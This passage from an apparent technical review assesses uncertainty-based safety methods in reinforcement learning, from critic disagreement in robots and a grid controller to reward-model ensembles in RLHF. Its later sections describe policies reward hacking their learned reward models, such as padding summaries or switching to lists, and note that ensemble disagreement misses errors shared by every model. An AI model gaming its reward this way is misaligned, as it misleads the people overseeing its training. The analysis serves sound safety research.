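Some safety claims rest on the return spread of a distributional critic, but neither OOD-RL-Bench nor the study by Nasvytis and colleagues includes this spread among its detectors. Two studies from 2025 come closer by testing uncertainty in predicted returns. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) used disagreement among critics. Prashant and colleagues compared their own detector with one based on dropout in the agent's value network.

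| Study | Uncertainty signal | Other signals | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittag and colleagues | Disagreement among dynamics models | Prediction error, density, time-series features and others | Observations and dynamics |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | None | Prediction error, time-series features, statistical tests for a change | Observations and dynamics |
| Danesh and colleagues | Critic disagreement | None | Dynamics (mass, friction) and starting conditions |
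| Prashant and colleagues | Variation under dropout and DropConnect | Reconstruction error, prediction error, time-series features | Dynamics, disturbed actions and rarely visited states |

None of the four studies measures whether return spread rises in OOD conditions. Hoel and colleagues gave their truck both kinds of alarm but tested only critic disagreement on the faster cars. The missing test would be easy to run in OOD-RL-Bench, where a detector only has to turn a recorded run into a list of scores. A distributional critic could supply its return spread at every step as the score. Anyone who relies on return spread as a warning could check it against the same nine changes.

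### Critic disagreement as a certificate

UARL, a method by Danesh and colleagues, uses critic disagreement to decide whether a robot's policy is ready to leave simulation. The designer first records runs in the real world with an existing safe controller. If the critics' disagreement about those recordings is above a threshold, the policy stays in simulation and trains on a wider range of masses or frictions. The designer repeats this until disagreement falls below the threshold.

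Danesh and colleagues argue that high disagreement guarantees that conditions are out of distribution. Their argument relies on the claim that changing a physical parameter, such as mass, must change a fixed policy's true average returns by at least some multiple of the parameter change. Their proof doesn't establish this, because they derive an upper limit on how far the change can move the critics' training targets and then use it as a lower limit. The claim is also false in general, since a change that affects only something no reward depends on, such as the brightness of a cabin light, leaves every return unchanged.

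Most changes in mass or friction do affect returns, so a designer could accept this claim in practice. Danesh and colleagues then infer that the critics will disagree, and this step has a bigger gap. A change in the true returns doesn't alter the critics' predictions, so disagreement can rise only if the robot reaches states where those predictions already differ.

They support the inference with an identity. If Q* is the true average return in the new conditions, and the critics' predictions Q_i have mean μ and variance σ², then

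average over i of (Q_i − Q*)² = σ² + (μ − Q*)²

High disagreement therefore guarantees a large average error, but the average error can also be large when disagreement is low, because the second term, the error that the critics share, can be any size.

UARL tries to close this gap by training the critics to be uncertain on data from simulations with altered physics. It adds a term to their loss that penalises each critic for predicting close to its own Bellman target on those data. Like the widening term in RACER, this term can create uncertainty only about the kinds of change that the designer samples. It also doesn't always make the critics disagree. Suppose that, for braking in some state, the target is 10 in data from a dry road and −50 in data from an icy road. If all the critics predict 10, they fit the dry data perfectly and stay far from the icy target, but they agree completely.

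Danesh and colleagues treat critic variance "purely as an epistemic measure", but they concede in the same sentence that it doesn't by itself distinguish irreducible noise from a real shift. When data is limited, noise also makes critics disagree, so a noisy but familiar state can set off the alarm. For example, if returns in a familiar state have a standard deviation of 50 and each critic learns from its own 25 runs, the critics' estimates of the average return have a standard deviation of 10.

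For safety, the more serious problem is that the policy goes onto the robot when disagreement is low. Danesh and colleagues state in an appendix that low disagreement is necessary but not sufficient for conditions to be familiar, unless the simulations cover the whole range of physical parameters. Critics can also agree by coincidence. High disagreement therefore certifies that conditions are unfamiliar, but the decision to deploy relies on low disagreement to show that they are familiar. It also assumes that the new policy will visit states like those recorded under the old controller, when it may visit different ones.

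The experiments are more encouraging than the proofs. Danesh and colleagues varied mass, friction and starting noise in simulated walking and swimming robots, one parameter at a time. When they multiplied a four-legged robot's mass by 5 and then 10, UARL consistently separated runs inside the trained range from runs outside it. Four earlier methods that use uncertainty did so only some of the time or hardly at all. The results appear as plots of critic variance, which show the separation but don't give a miss rate. The threshold is also described unclearly, in one place as the 5th percentile of variances in familiar runs, which would flag 95% of those runs, and elsewhere as a 95% confidence interval.

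The tests also favour the method because they change the same parameter that the designer randomised during training. They show that critics trained with altered masses can recognise a much heavier robot, but provide little evidence that the critics would recognise a different kind of change, such as a damaged leg.

In another experiment, critic variance on the target recordings fell over three phases of training while return in the target conditions rose. Danesh and colleagues take this as evidence that variance is a good proxy for performance. But training on a wider range of masses could cause both trends, so the result doesn't show that variance can identify the dangerous policy among several with the same amount of training.

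The method was also tested on a real four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, using ten recorded runs. A policy trained with up to 1 kg of added or removed mass failed the check. After training with up to 3 kg, it passed and then walked with a 3 kg load on concrete, carpet and coated stone for 60 seconds at a time without failing. This is good evidence that the policy could handle a load within its training range. The first policy was not run on the robot because it failed the check, so the trial can't show whether it would have failed there.

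### Modelling transitions instead

Prashant and colleagues use transitions between states rather than critics. They train five conditional variational autoencoders, which compress the next state and then reconstruct it using the current state as a guide. Reconstruction error should be low for transitions that were common in training and high for rare or impossible ones. The alarm goes off when all five errors exceed a threshold based on errors in the training environment.

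Because the detector uses the actual next state, it can detect ice from the first skid, before the car reaches a state it has never been in. It can't warn before that skid. Both points also apply to prediction error.

Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate of 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. They set the alarm threshold so that a fraction δ of the errors from the training environment fall below it. This makes the guarantee weak, because with one autoencoder the false alarm rate is also 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the alarm goes off for 95% of normal transitions. If errors in changed conditions are at least as large as normal ones, it also catches at least 95% of changed transitions, but a random alarm that goes off 95% of the time would meet the same guarantee. With δ = 0.95, false alarms fall to 5%, and so does the guaranteed detection rate.

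Requiring all five autoencoders to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also reduce detection. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false alarm rate. Calibration on training data can control how often the detector flags normal transitions, but even unlimited training data can't determine how often it will flag changed ones, because that depends on the change.

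The detector's measured performance supports its use better than the guarantee does. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks, half of them in an unaltered environment. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors on changed physics, such as a new gravity or mass, and for two of those detectors on rarely visited states.

| Task | Dropout, rare states | Dropout, changed physics | Autoencoders, rare states | Autoencoders, changed physics | Prediction error, changed physics |
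|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing | 0.850 | 0.583 | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.632 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.877 | 0.376 | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.853 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.614 | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| Cart and pole | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.647 |

The dropout detector comes closest here to a warning based on the agent's own predictions of return. It did well on rare states but much worse on changed physics. For the four-legged robot, an AUROC of 0.376 means its uncertainty was usually lower after the change than before. The theory predicts this pattern for a network that takes only states and actions as input.

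The good results on rare states don't show that a signal detects ignorance. Prashant and colleagues compared frequently visited states with predictable outcomes to rarely visited states with nearly random outcomes, so a signal that measured only intrinsic randomness could score well. The test is fair under their definition of OOD, which is broad enough to include states with very random outcomes. Showing that a signal detects ignorance would also require testing familiar states with random outcomes and unfamiliar states with predictable ones.

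### A high average and a missed fault

A mean AUROC weights every change in the benchmark equally. A detector that scores 1 on eight changes and 0.5, no better than chance, on the ninth has a mean of 0.944. In use, only the changes that occur and cause harm matter, and the ninth may be the only one that does both.

In OOD-RL-Bench, prediction error had the highest mean AUROC of the eight detectors. But when only the main engine's effect changed, its average delay was 334 steps, the maximum, so its alarm did not go off in any of the 20 runs. This implies, with 95% confidence, a miss rate above 86% for that change at that threshold. OOD-RL-Bench set the threshold at the highest score in a set of clean data, which keeps false alarms rare but makes the detector slow to react.

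If that fault is the one that makes the craft crash, high scores on the other changes won't prevent the crash. Lowering the threshold helps little, because catching 95% of the changed steps would also flag 88% of the normal ones, and a craft that switched to its fallback that often would hardly ever use its learned policy.

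## Published systems: safety claims set against their evidence

A published system usually combines several parts, such as a risk measure, an ensemble of critics, a limit on actions and a fallback. The experiments so far mostly tested these parts one at a time. To judge a system's safety claim, a reader has to compare the danger its designers name with both the uncertainty the system responds to and the test the designers ran.

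### A navigation robot and a borrowed guarantee

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to pass a series of waypoints without hitting obstacles. They warn of harm to people, other robots, the surroundings or the robot itself. One of their reasons for risk aversion is that accurate models of complex surroundings are impractical. They argue that in such surroundings, policies that optimise certain risk measures "actually provide guarantees on robustness to modelling errors". They cite Chow and colleagues' theorem, which equates CVaR with a worst-case average return.

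The theorem is correct, but at the paper's settings it covers only small errors. The most cautious CVaR setting was α = 0.25, which allows up to a fourfold increase in the probability of a trajectory. Over 100 steps, that covers a uniform error of about 1.4% per step. The simulated episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the error covered per step was even smaller.

They also tried a power-law risk measure, which gives the return at quantile level u a weight of (1 − β)(1 − u)^(−β), where β is negative. The weight falls smoothly from the worst return to the best. At β = −1.5, the setting with the fewest collisions, it falls from 2.5 to near zero, so no outcome is treated as more than 2.5 times as probable as it is in the simulator.

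The robot also differs from the agent in Chow and colleagues' theorem in how it handles its risk level. The agent updates the level after every transition, whereas the robot keeps one level for the whole episode and applies it afresh in each state. The worst-case bound still holds for the robot's final policy, as long as its critic has accurately learned the simulator's return distribution, but that policy may not be the most robust one available. The robot doesn't estimate model ignorance, so its objective responds only to randomness in the simulator.

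The tests measured collisions under limited sensing, not model error. Choi and colleagues trained each agent in 500 randomly generated layouts and tested it for 500 episodes in 50 new ones. In one version the agent saw only about a quarter of the circle around it, and in the other it saw all round but only in every tenth direction. An ordinary agent averaged 1.76 collisions per episode with the narrow view and 1.62 with the sparse view. The risk-averse agent, at α = 0.25, averaged 0.67 and 0.19.

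Risk aversion explains only part of this improvement. At α = 1, where the robot ignores risk, it already averaged 1.15 and 0.55 collisions, so more than half of the reduction came from other differences, such as the distributional critic or training at many risk levels at once. Risk aversion mattered more in a variant that learned from each experience only at the risk level used to collect it. With the narrow view, that variant averaged 1.59 collisions at α = 1 and 0.68 at α = 0.25. Choi and colleagues also doubled the collision penalty for an agent with an ordinary critic, but this helped less, and the agent averaged 1.58 and 0.81 collisions.

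The new layouts came from the same generator and had the same simulated physics, so these results show that the robot copes with new rooms. The only test of an inaccurate model was a trial on a real robot in an office, where each agent drove a 53.7-metre course once in each direction. The ordinary agent had five collisions in its two runs, while eight risk-averse agents had a total of two in 16 runs.

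This is encouraging, since the office differed from the simulator. But no distributional agent with α = 1 drove the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether risk aversion or the distributional critic prevented the collisions. A direct test would change the wheel grip or obstacle speed by known amounts and compare α = 1 with α = 0.25 at each setting.

Choi and colleagues present the guarantee as a motivation and don't list it among their contributions. They also acknowledge that a single network can be overconfident far from its training data, and describe earlier robots that used dropout and bootstrapped networks for that reason. A reader who took the introduction to describe the robot's tested abilities would still overestimate them.

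### RACER: a small car that learns at speed

RACER, Stachowicz and Levine's driving system, includes an estimate of model ignorance. It learns to drive a tenth-scale car off-road as fast as possible, and the dangers during training are rollovers and high-speed collisions. Stachowicz and Levine claim that its CVaR objective "automatically avoids out-of-distribution states when equipped with an estimator for epistemic uncertainty". With that condition, they don't credit CVaR alone with recognising unfamiliar states.

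The first of RACER's three main parts is an ensemble of distributional critics, each of which learns from its own targets. RACER pools their predictions into a mixture and chooses actions by the mixture's CVaR, which is never higher than the average of the critics' separate CVaRs. The second part is a loss term that widens the predicted distribution of returns for actions outside the car's current limits.

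The third part is a speed limit that starts low and adapts during training. RACER raises the limit when a higher one would improve the predicted CVaR. Speeds well above the limit have a wide predicted return distribution and therefore a poor CVaR. As the car gathers experience near the limit, the predictions there become narrower and the limit can rise. This works only if slow driving is safe from the start, an assumption that Stachowicz and Levine list as a limitation.

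In one simulated drive, only one critic in the ensemble predicts a possible failure shortly before the car rolls over. The average predicted return stays high, but the CVaR drops sharply, though too late to save the car. For example, suppose four of five critics predict a return of 10 for certain, and the fifth predicts a 25% chance of −100 and a 75% chance of 10. The mixture has an average of 4.5 but a CVaR of −45 at α = 0.1. In another drive, the critics detect a possible rollover and the car recovers by steering downhill.

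Disagreement among critics doesn't always lower the CVaR, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Suppose one critic predicts a return of 10 or 5 with equal probability, and another predicts 10 or −5. At α = 0.5 their separate CVaRs are 5 and −5, which average to 0. The CVaR of the mixture is also 0, so pooling the critics adds no caution even though they disagree about the bad outcomes. Stachowicz and Levine found that such cases are unusual among randomly generated mixtures of bell curves, but they didn't run the same check on a trained car's critics.

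### Which part of RACER prevents failures

On the real car, RACER reached 3.32 metres per second, 14% faster than an ordinary agent's 2.92. It failed twice during training, while the ordinary agent failed four times. The paper's introduction describes this as "cutting failures during the course of training by more than half", but the reduction is exactly half. The counts are also too small to show much, because six failures would split at least this favourably about one time in three if both agents had the same true failure rate. Two of the ordinary agent's failures happened above 2 metres per second, and none of RACER's did.

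The simulations provide much stronger evidence. Stachowicz and Levine trained each version five times for 250,000 steps, on flat ground, on bumpy ground and in a running task where a simulated cheetah has to stay upright. They also removed parts of RACER to see how the failures changed.

| Version | Failures on flat ground | On bumpy ground | In the running task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 287 | 363 | 152 |
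| RACER without its estimate of model ignorance | 122 | 165 | 23 |
| RACER without the adaptive speed limit | 108 | 152 | 26 |
| Full RACER | 69 | 100 | 11 |

With CVaR, the distributional critic and the adaptive limit but no estimate of ignorance, RACER still achieved about three quarters of the full reduction in failures on both kinds of ground. Adding the estimate then removed about 40% of the remaining failures. The adaptive limit made a similar difference when Stachowicz and Levine added it last. In the running task, failure counts varied so much between training runs that the difference between 11 and 23 is less certain.

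No version in the ablation table uses CVaR alone, without the limit or the estimate of ignorance, so the table can't separate the effect of CVaR from that of the limit. A separate comparison of risk levels shows that CVaR does matter. Averaging over the worst tenth of outcomes led to far fewer failures and faster driving than ignoring risk. Performance fell steeply when the agent considered only the worst twentieth or less.

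Stachowicz and Levine removed the ensemble and the widening term together, so their results don't show which one prevented the failures. This matters for the claim about unfamiliar states, because if the widening term prevented most of the failures, the results are little evidence that an ensemble would detect a change the designers did not anticipate.

In the running task, RACER averaged 11 failures and a planning method called MPPI averaged 1. This is the one exception to Stachowicz and Levine's claim that RACER had far fewer failures than every baseline, and they overlook it. The two methods' speeds in that task have identical means and standard deviations, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

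RACER's evidence supports the claim that a car moving gradually from familiar speeds to unfamiliar ones while learning fails less often if it takes both chance and ignorance into account. The car and the type of ground stayed the same during each training run, so none of the tests covers a worn tyre or a wet track after training. RACER still rolled over about once every 3,600 steps on flat ground. Stachowicz and Levine state that they aim to reduce failures during training, not to provide the safety constraint that a full-size automated car would need.

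### BCPPO: disagreement as a training penalty

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use critic disagreement without modelling the distribution of outcomes. Their agents earn rewards and separately incur safety costs, and a standard method keeps the average safety cost below a budget. They point out that an average can hide rare disasters. For example, a policy that has a safety cost of 0 in 95% of runs and 100 in the rest has an average of only 5.

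BCPPO trains five critics to predict the average future cost, each on a random 80% of the samples at every update. It penalizes the agent's actions based on σ, the standard deviation of the five predictions. Hou and colleagues calculate the penalty with Bachelier's option-pricing formula, which gives the expected amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold. Because they set the threshold 1.795 standard deviations above the critics' average prediction, the average cancels out and the penalty is always about 0.0145σ.

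The penalty is based on the tail of a normal curve fitted to the critics' predictions, so it doesn't measure how costs vary between runs. The phrase "tail-risk-aware" in the paper's title and the method's confidence level of 0.95 could wrongly suggest a penalty on the worst 5% of runs. If all five critics correctly predict an average cost of 5 for the policy above, the penalty is practically zero, even though one run in twenty costs 100.

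Hou and colleagues write in their abstract that "the disagreement penalty is neither a tail-event probability nor a guaranteed error bound". They add that critics can agree because they share a bias, and that the penalty does not control random hazards that the data cover well.

They also prove that the measured variance gets closer to an ideal value as critics are added, but warn that this result does not "establish OOD detection by itself". The proof assumes independent critics, whereas the critics they examined had an average correlation of 0.917. Adding critics makes the measure of their disagreement more precise but doesn't show that the disagreement comes from a lack of data.

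Hou and colleagues tested this on 15 trained policies. For each policy, they removed one region of the recorded data and trained new cost critics on the rest. The region was either the fifth of the states with the largest readings or the fifth furthest along a random direction. They trained control critics on the same number of samples drawn from all the recordings. They then measured how well disagreement identified the removed region in separate episodes.

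Removing the large readings raised the AUROC from 0.585 to 0.753, and removing the region along the random direction raised it from 0.571 to 0.670. Most of the advantage remained when the experimenters gave the control critics noisy targets. The test is well designed because it separates the effect of missing data from the effects of a smaller sample and of noise. It supports the claim that disagreement responds to gaps in the data, but an AUROC of 0.753 is far too low for a reliable alarm.

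Disagreement did not help find the critics' errors. Over 223,607 steps of ordinary evaluation, its correlation with the size of the prediction error was −0.03, and it identified the largest tenth of the errors with an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Hou and colleagues suggest that shared training targets may be one reason.

The evidence that the penalty makes the final policies safer is weaker. In a comparison of seven methods on five simulated tasks, no other method beat BCPPO on both average return and CVaR in any task. But each policy had only 20 test episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode. The harm was also artificial. The cost spiked whenever the combined size of the agent's readings exceeded a fixed limit. When Hou and colleagues removed the penalty in shorter runs on three tasks, the average CVaR of the cost fell from 0.414 to 0.356 in one task and rose from 0.515 to 0.550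 in another. Both changes were small compared with the variation between training runs.

The results are mixed partly because the penalty is usually inactive. It has an effect only while the agent is under pressure to lower its average cost, which was the case in 14% of the logged training updates overall and 0.1% in a walking task. Disagreement therefore can't explain BCPPO's result in the walking task, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. They also discard the critics after training, so the agent can't use disagreement to detect later changes in conditions.

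The comparison shows that a low risk score can be worthless. On one navigation task, WCSAC, an earlier risk-averse method with a Gaussian critic, had the lowest CVaR of the cost but an average return of about zero. Hou and colleagues caution that this result applies only to their own reproduction of the method. Stachowicz and Levine saw something similar in their running task, where WCSAC failed only 14 times on average but moved at 0.03 metres per second, which gave it little opportunity to fall.

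### A power grid with a fallback

A system that keeps its critics after training can use them to hand over control. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, describes such a controller for a local electricity network. It sets generator output, battery charging and transformer voltage. Unusual demand, storm damage, ageing cables or false sensor data planted by an attacker could overload lines or push voltages outside their limits. Zhang claims "improved constraint compliance in diverse operating conditions".

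The controller has several distributional critics, and each predicts the return distribution four times, with different units dropped out each time. Zhang measures chance by the average variance within these distributions, and ignorance by how far the distributions lie from their quantile-by-quantile average.

These two numbers don't add up to the total variance, although Zhang describes them as a decomposition of total uncertainty. The number for chance comes from the law of total variance, and the number for ignorance comes from Clements and colleagues. For the junction with a quiet and a busy model, they are 32 and 20, which sum to 52. The total variance is only 36, so they overlap by 16. The overlap doesn't affect the alarm, which uses only the number for ignorance, but it would mislead an operator who read the two numbers as shares of the total variance.

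The estimate of ignorance also depends on design choices. Variation under dropout does not necessarily shrink as the amount of data grows. The training loss also rewards the critics for predicting different average returns on the training data. This keeps them from becoming identical but adds disagreement that doesn't come from missing data. Zhang sets a separate alarm threshold for each trained model because the raw numbers are not comparable between models.

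The grid controller's estimate of chance plays no part in its decisions. Its policy maximises the average return after a penalty for violations, and only model ignorance triggers the fallback. The controller can therefore take an action even when it estimates that the outcome is highly variable. Hoel and colleagues' truck, by contrast, could stop because of either chance or ignorance.

When ignorance exceeds the threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and finds the cheapest settings that satisfy the network's limits at that moment. Zhang chooses the threshold from states in which the learned policy did much worse than a reference policy. With a tolerance of 10%, the threshold catches 90% of those harmful states. Choosing the threshold this way is better than using familiar data alone, but the 90% applies only to harmful states like those in the calibration set, which came from artificial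 changes in demand, solar output and prices.

At that tolerance, the fallback took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in harmful states. A fallback triggered at random in 75.8% of episodes would remove about 76% of that excess on average, so the critics provide useful information. With a tolerance of 20%, the fallback took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using the conventional optimiser most of the time. The overall rate also doesn't show how often the fallback would take over on an ordinary day.

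Critic disagreement was only slightly better than simpler methods at detecting changed conditions. With eleven critics, it had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.977 for a method that measures how rare the policy network's internal features are in normal data. When set to catch 95% of changed episodes, both had false alarm rates of about 6%. Disagreement among five critics had an AUROC of 0.979 and a false alarm rate of 8%.

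Disagreement was much better than the simpler methods at showing which changes were harmful. Its rank correlation was 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with excess constraint cost. For the simpler methods, the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22 with lost reward and at most 0.11 with excess constraint cost. This is the paper's strongest result, because an operator needs to know about harmful changes more than harmless ones.

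Zhang's correlation between disagreement and harm doesn't necessarily contradict the BCPPO experiment, in which disagreement didn't track the critics' errors. Hou and colleagues compared single steps under ordinary conditions, while Zhang compared whole episodes under changes of very different sizes. A large change can raise both disagreement and harm, which would produce a correlation even if disagreement predicted little about individual decisions.

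The tests don't cover ageing cables, one of the dangers Zhang names in the introduction. They include sudden demand, lost solar output, noisy sensors, planted data, and records from real households and weather stations. These change the agent's readings or the daily patterns of demand, supply and price, but not the physical properties of the network. Zhang describes cable wear as small, cumulative and often indistinguishable from noise, which makes it one of the hardest changes to detect.

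The tests with planted data have a similar gap, because the simulated attacker tried only to lower the predicted return or raise the predicted cost. Disagreement generally rose as this attacker altered the readings more, but an attacker who knew about the alarm could also try to keep disagreement low. As with UARL, the robot method that approves policies for deployment, low disagreement doesn't rule out an error that all the critics share.

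### The four systems compared

| System | Danger | Uncertainty it responds to | Main test | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation robot | Collisions, partly from inaccurate models | Randomness in the simulator | New layouts from the same generator; two office runs per agent | Fewer collisions in new layouts; little evidence on model error |
| RACER | Rollovers and crashes during training | Chance and ignorance, pooled | Failures during training, with parts removed | Fewer failures while learning; no evidence on changes after training |
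| BCPPO | Rare high costs where data are thin | Disagreement about average cost, during training only | Missing-data test; comparison on artificial costs | Disagreement responds to missing data; no clear evidence that it makes policies safer |
| Grid controller | Overloads and voltage violations in unusual conditions | Ignorance triggers the fallback; chance is only reported | Simulated and recorded changes in demand, supply and sensors | A useful alarm for the changes tested; no evidence on ageing equipment |

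Only the paper on the navigation robot appeals to a guarantee against model error that its tests barely examine. The other three papers all distinguish chance from ignorance, and two of them state that their methods don't guarantee safety. Because these four cases weren't randomly selected, they can't show how common the confusion is among published systems. Estimating that would require a random sample of papers on risk-averse agents, with several readers independently recording what each paper claims and what its tests measured.

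## Learned reward models: variance as a warning of unfamiliar outputs

The designers of the robots and the grid controller wrote the reward themselves. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people's judgements. The learned reward can also be wrong, and some methods penalise outputs whose predicted reward is uncertain.

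### How a policy finds its reward model's mistakes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model is a network that learns to score responses so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r is the score, so a response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting behaviour. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score.

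Developers fear reward hacking, where the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores high. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as decision-making under misspecification. Training also causes distribution shift by moving the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the raters' data.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one response in 1,000. If we sample 1,000 responses at random and pick the one with the highest score, it has a 63% chance of being one of these mistakes. The planning car had the same problem when it searched for hazard cells without recorded crashes.

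### Raters who disagree

A single reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained such models to capture hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. They state that the predicted variance does not represent uncertainty from limited data and need not disappear with infinite data. This variance is therefore aleatoric relative to that reward model, although some of it would become predictable if developers gave the model the hidden context.

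Their main experiment used a dialogue dataset in which half the comparisons came from raters asked to choose the more helpful response and half from raters asked to choose the more harmless one. The reward model wasn't given the instruction behind each comparison. The researchers then tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They measured the jailbreak rate, the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

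The risk-averse version ranks responses by the 0.01 quantile of the predicted distribution. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so the rule penalizes variance. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.7, while a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
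|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Risk aversion cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate by more than half. However, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary reward model before risk aversion was applied, so the improvement over the ordinary model was smaller, from 25.1% to 13.4%. The researchers didn't train a policy on these scores, so the rates describe how the reward model ranks pairs of answers, not how often a chatbot would give a harmful one.

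This result concerns disagreement among people. The harmlessness raters had already marked down harmful answers, so the data included examples of the danger, just as the training traffic for Hoel and colleagues' truck included collisions. For a kind of response that no rater has seen, the predicted spread is only an extrapolation, like a critic's predicted spread of returns in an unfamiliar state.

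*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) supports the same reading of predicted spread. Its reward model more often predicted distributions with several peaks when people disagreed more about an example. This is good evidence that the model had learned about the raters, but it doesn't show whether the predictions also spread out on unfamiliar responses.

Penalising disagreement can also do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and don't want to read about grants for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grants is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need them and −1 to everyone else, while leaving them out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning them has the higher average, 1.2, but its 0.01 quantile is −1, compared with 0 for leaving them out, so a chatbot following a risk-averse rule would leave them out.

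### Several reward models

Training several reward models gives a measure of ignorance, just as training several critics does. Averaging the reward models' scores may help even without a penalty. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed this on a small two-room map, where an agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. A reward network learned from simulated comparisons of the agent's behaviour, but it had little data from outside because the agent rarely went there.

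The experimenters then froze the learned reward and computed a new policy from it. With a single network, some new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent.

Single networks had assigned falsely high rewards to places outside, and averaging the networks' outputs reduced those rewards. If five errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 4, their average has a standard deviation of about 1.8. This result concerns model ignorance, but nobody used the networks' disagreement as a warning. McKinney and colleagues also caution that what worked in their small experiments may not work at a larger scale.

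In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested penalties on language models, using five reward models that differed in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They compared the average score with two conservative rules: the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance. If the scores are 9, 9, 9, 9 and −1, the average is 7 and the variance is 16, so both conservative rules give −1 when λ = 0.5.

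A much larger "gold" reward model, used in place of human raters, labelled the training data and scored the final responses. In some runs the experimenters mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, the gold score never began to fall under either conservative rule, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy.

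When the policy was trained by reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced reward hacking but removed it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

This is the best evidence here that penalising disagreement can work better than averaging. But the mislabelling was random, whereas real raters can share a bias, such as a liking for long answers. A reward model that learned such a bias would fit its data and still misjudge quality. The experiment could not include this kind of error, because the gold model that supplied the labels also defined quality.

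Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people and reached a more cautious conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models. On familiar data, the models' accuracies differed by only about one percentage point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Disagreement also grew as a policy was trained against one of them, so it did increase with distribution shift.

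Averaging helped more when the models had been pretrained separately. In a summarisation task, responses chosen by the average of five separately pretrained models beat the starting policy's responses 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an average of models that shared their pretraining, as those of Coste and colleagues did, and 85.3% for a typical single model. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average added little, and the plain average usually performed best or close to it.

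The judge in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it could share the errors it was meant to detect. A separate language model judge without that training detected more reward hacking.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several reward hacks that ensembles didn't prevent. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

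All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so the variance in their scores gave no warning. The raters' data showed a slight preference for longer outputs, which the growth in length exaggerated, but no preference for lists. The models probably agreed because they extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much disagreement can reveal. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each. Then

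variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

With five models, Var(c) = 9 and Var(u) = 1, the average error has a variance of 9.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. With Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 10, the variance is 2 and the disagreement is 8. The second set of models disagrees ten times as much, but its average is much more accurate.

Searching through more responses makes the common error more harmful. Suppose the average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Then, with K candidates, the expected overstatement of the chosen response's reward is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With 32 candidates, this bound is 8.0 in the first example and 3.7 in the second.

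Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the models share. If every model overrates a response by 3 points, its scores are identical to those of an accurately rated response that is 3 points better. Telling the two cases apart requires an outside check, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

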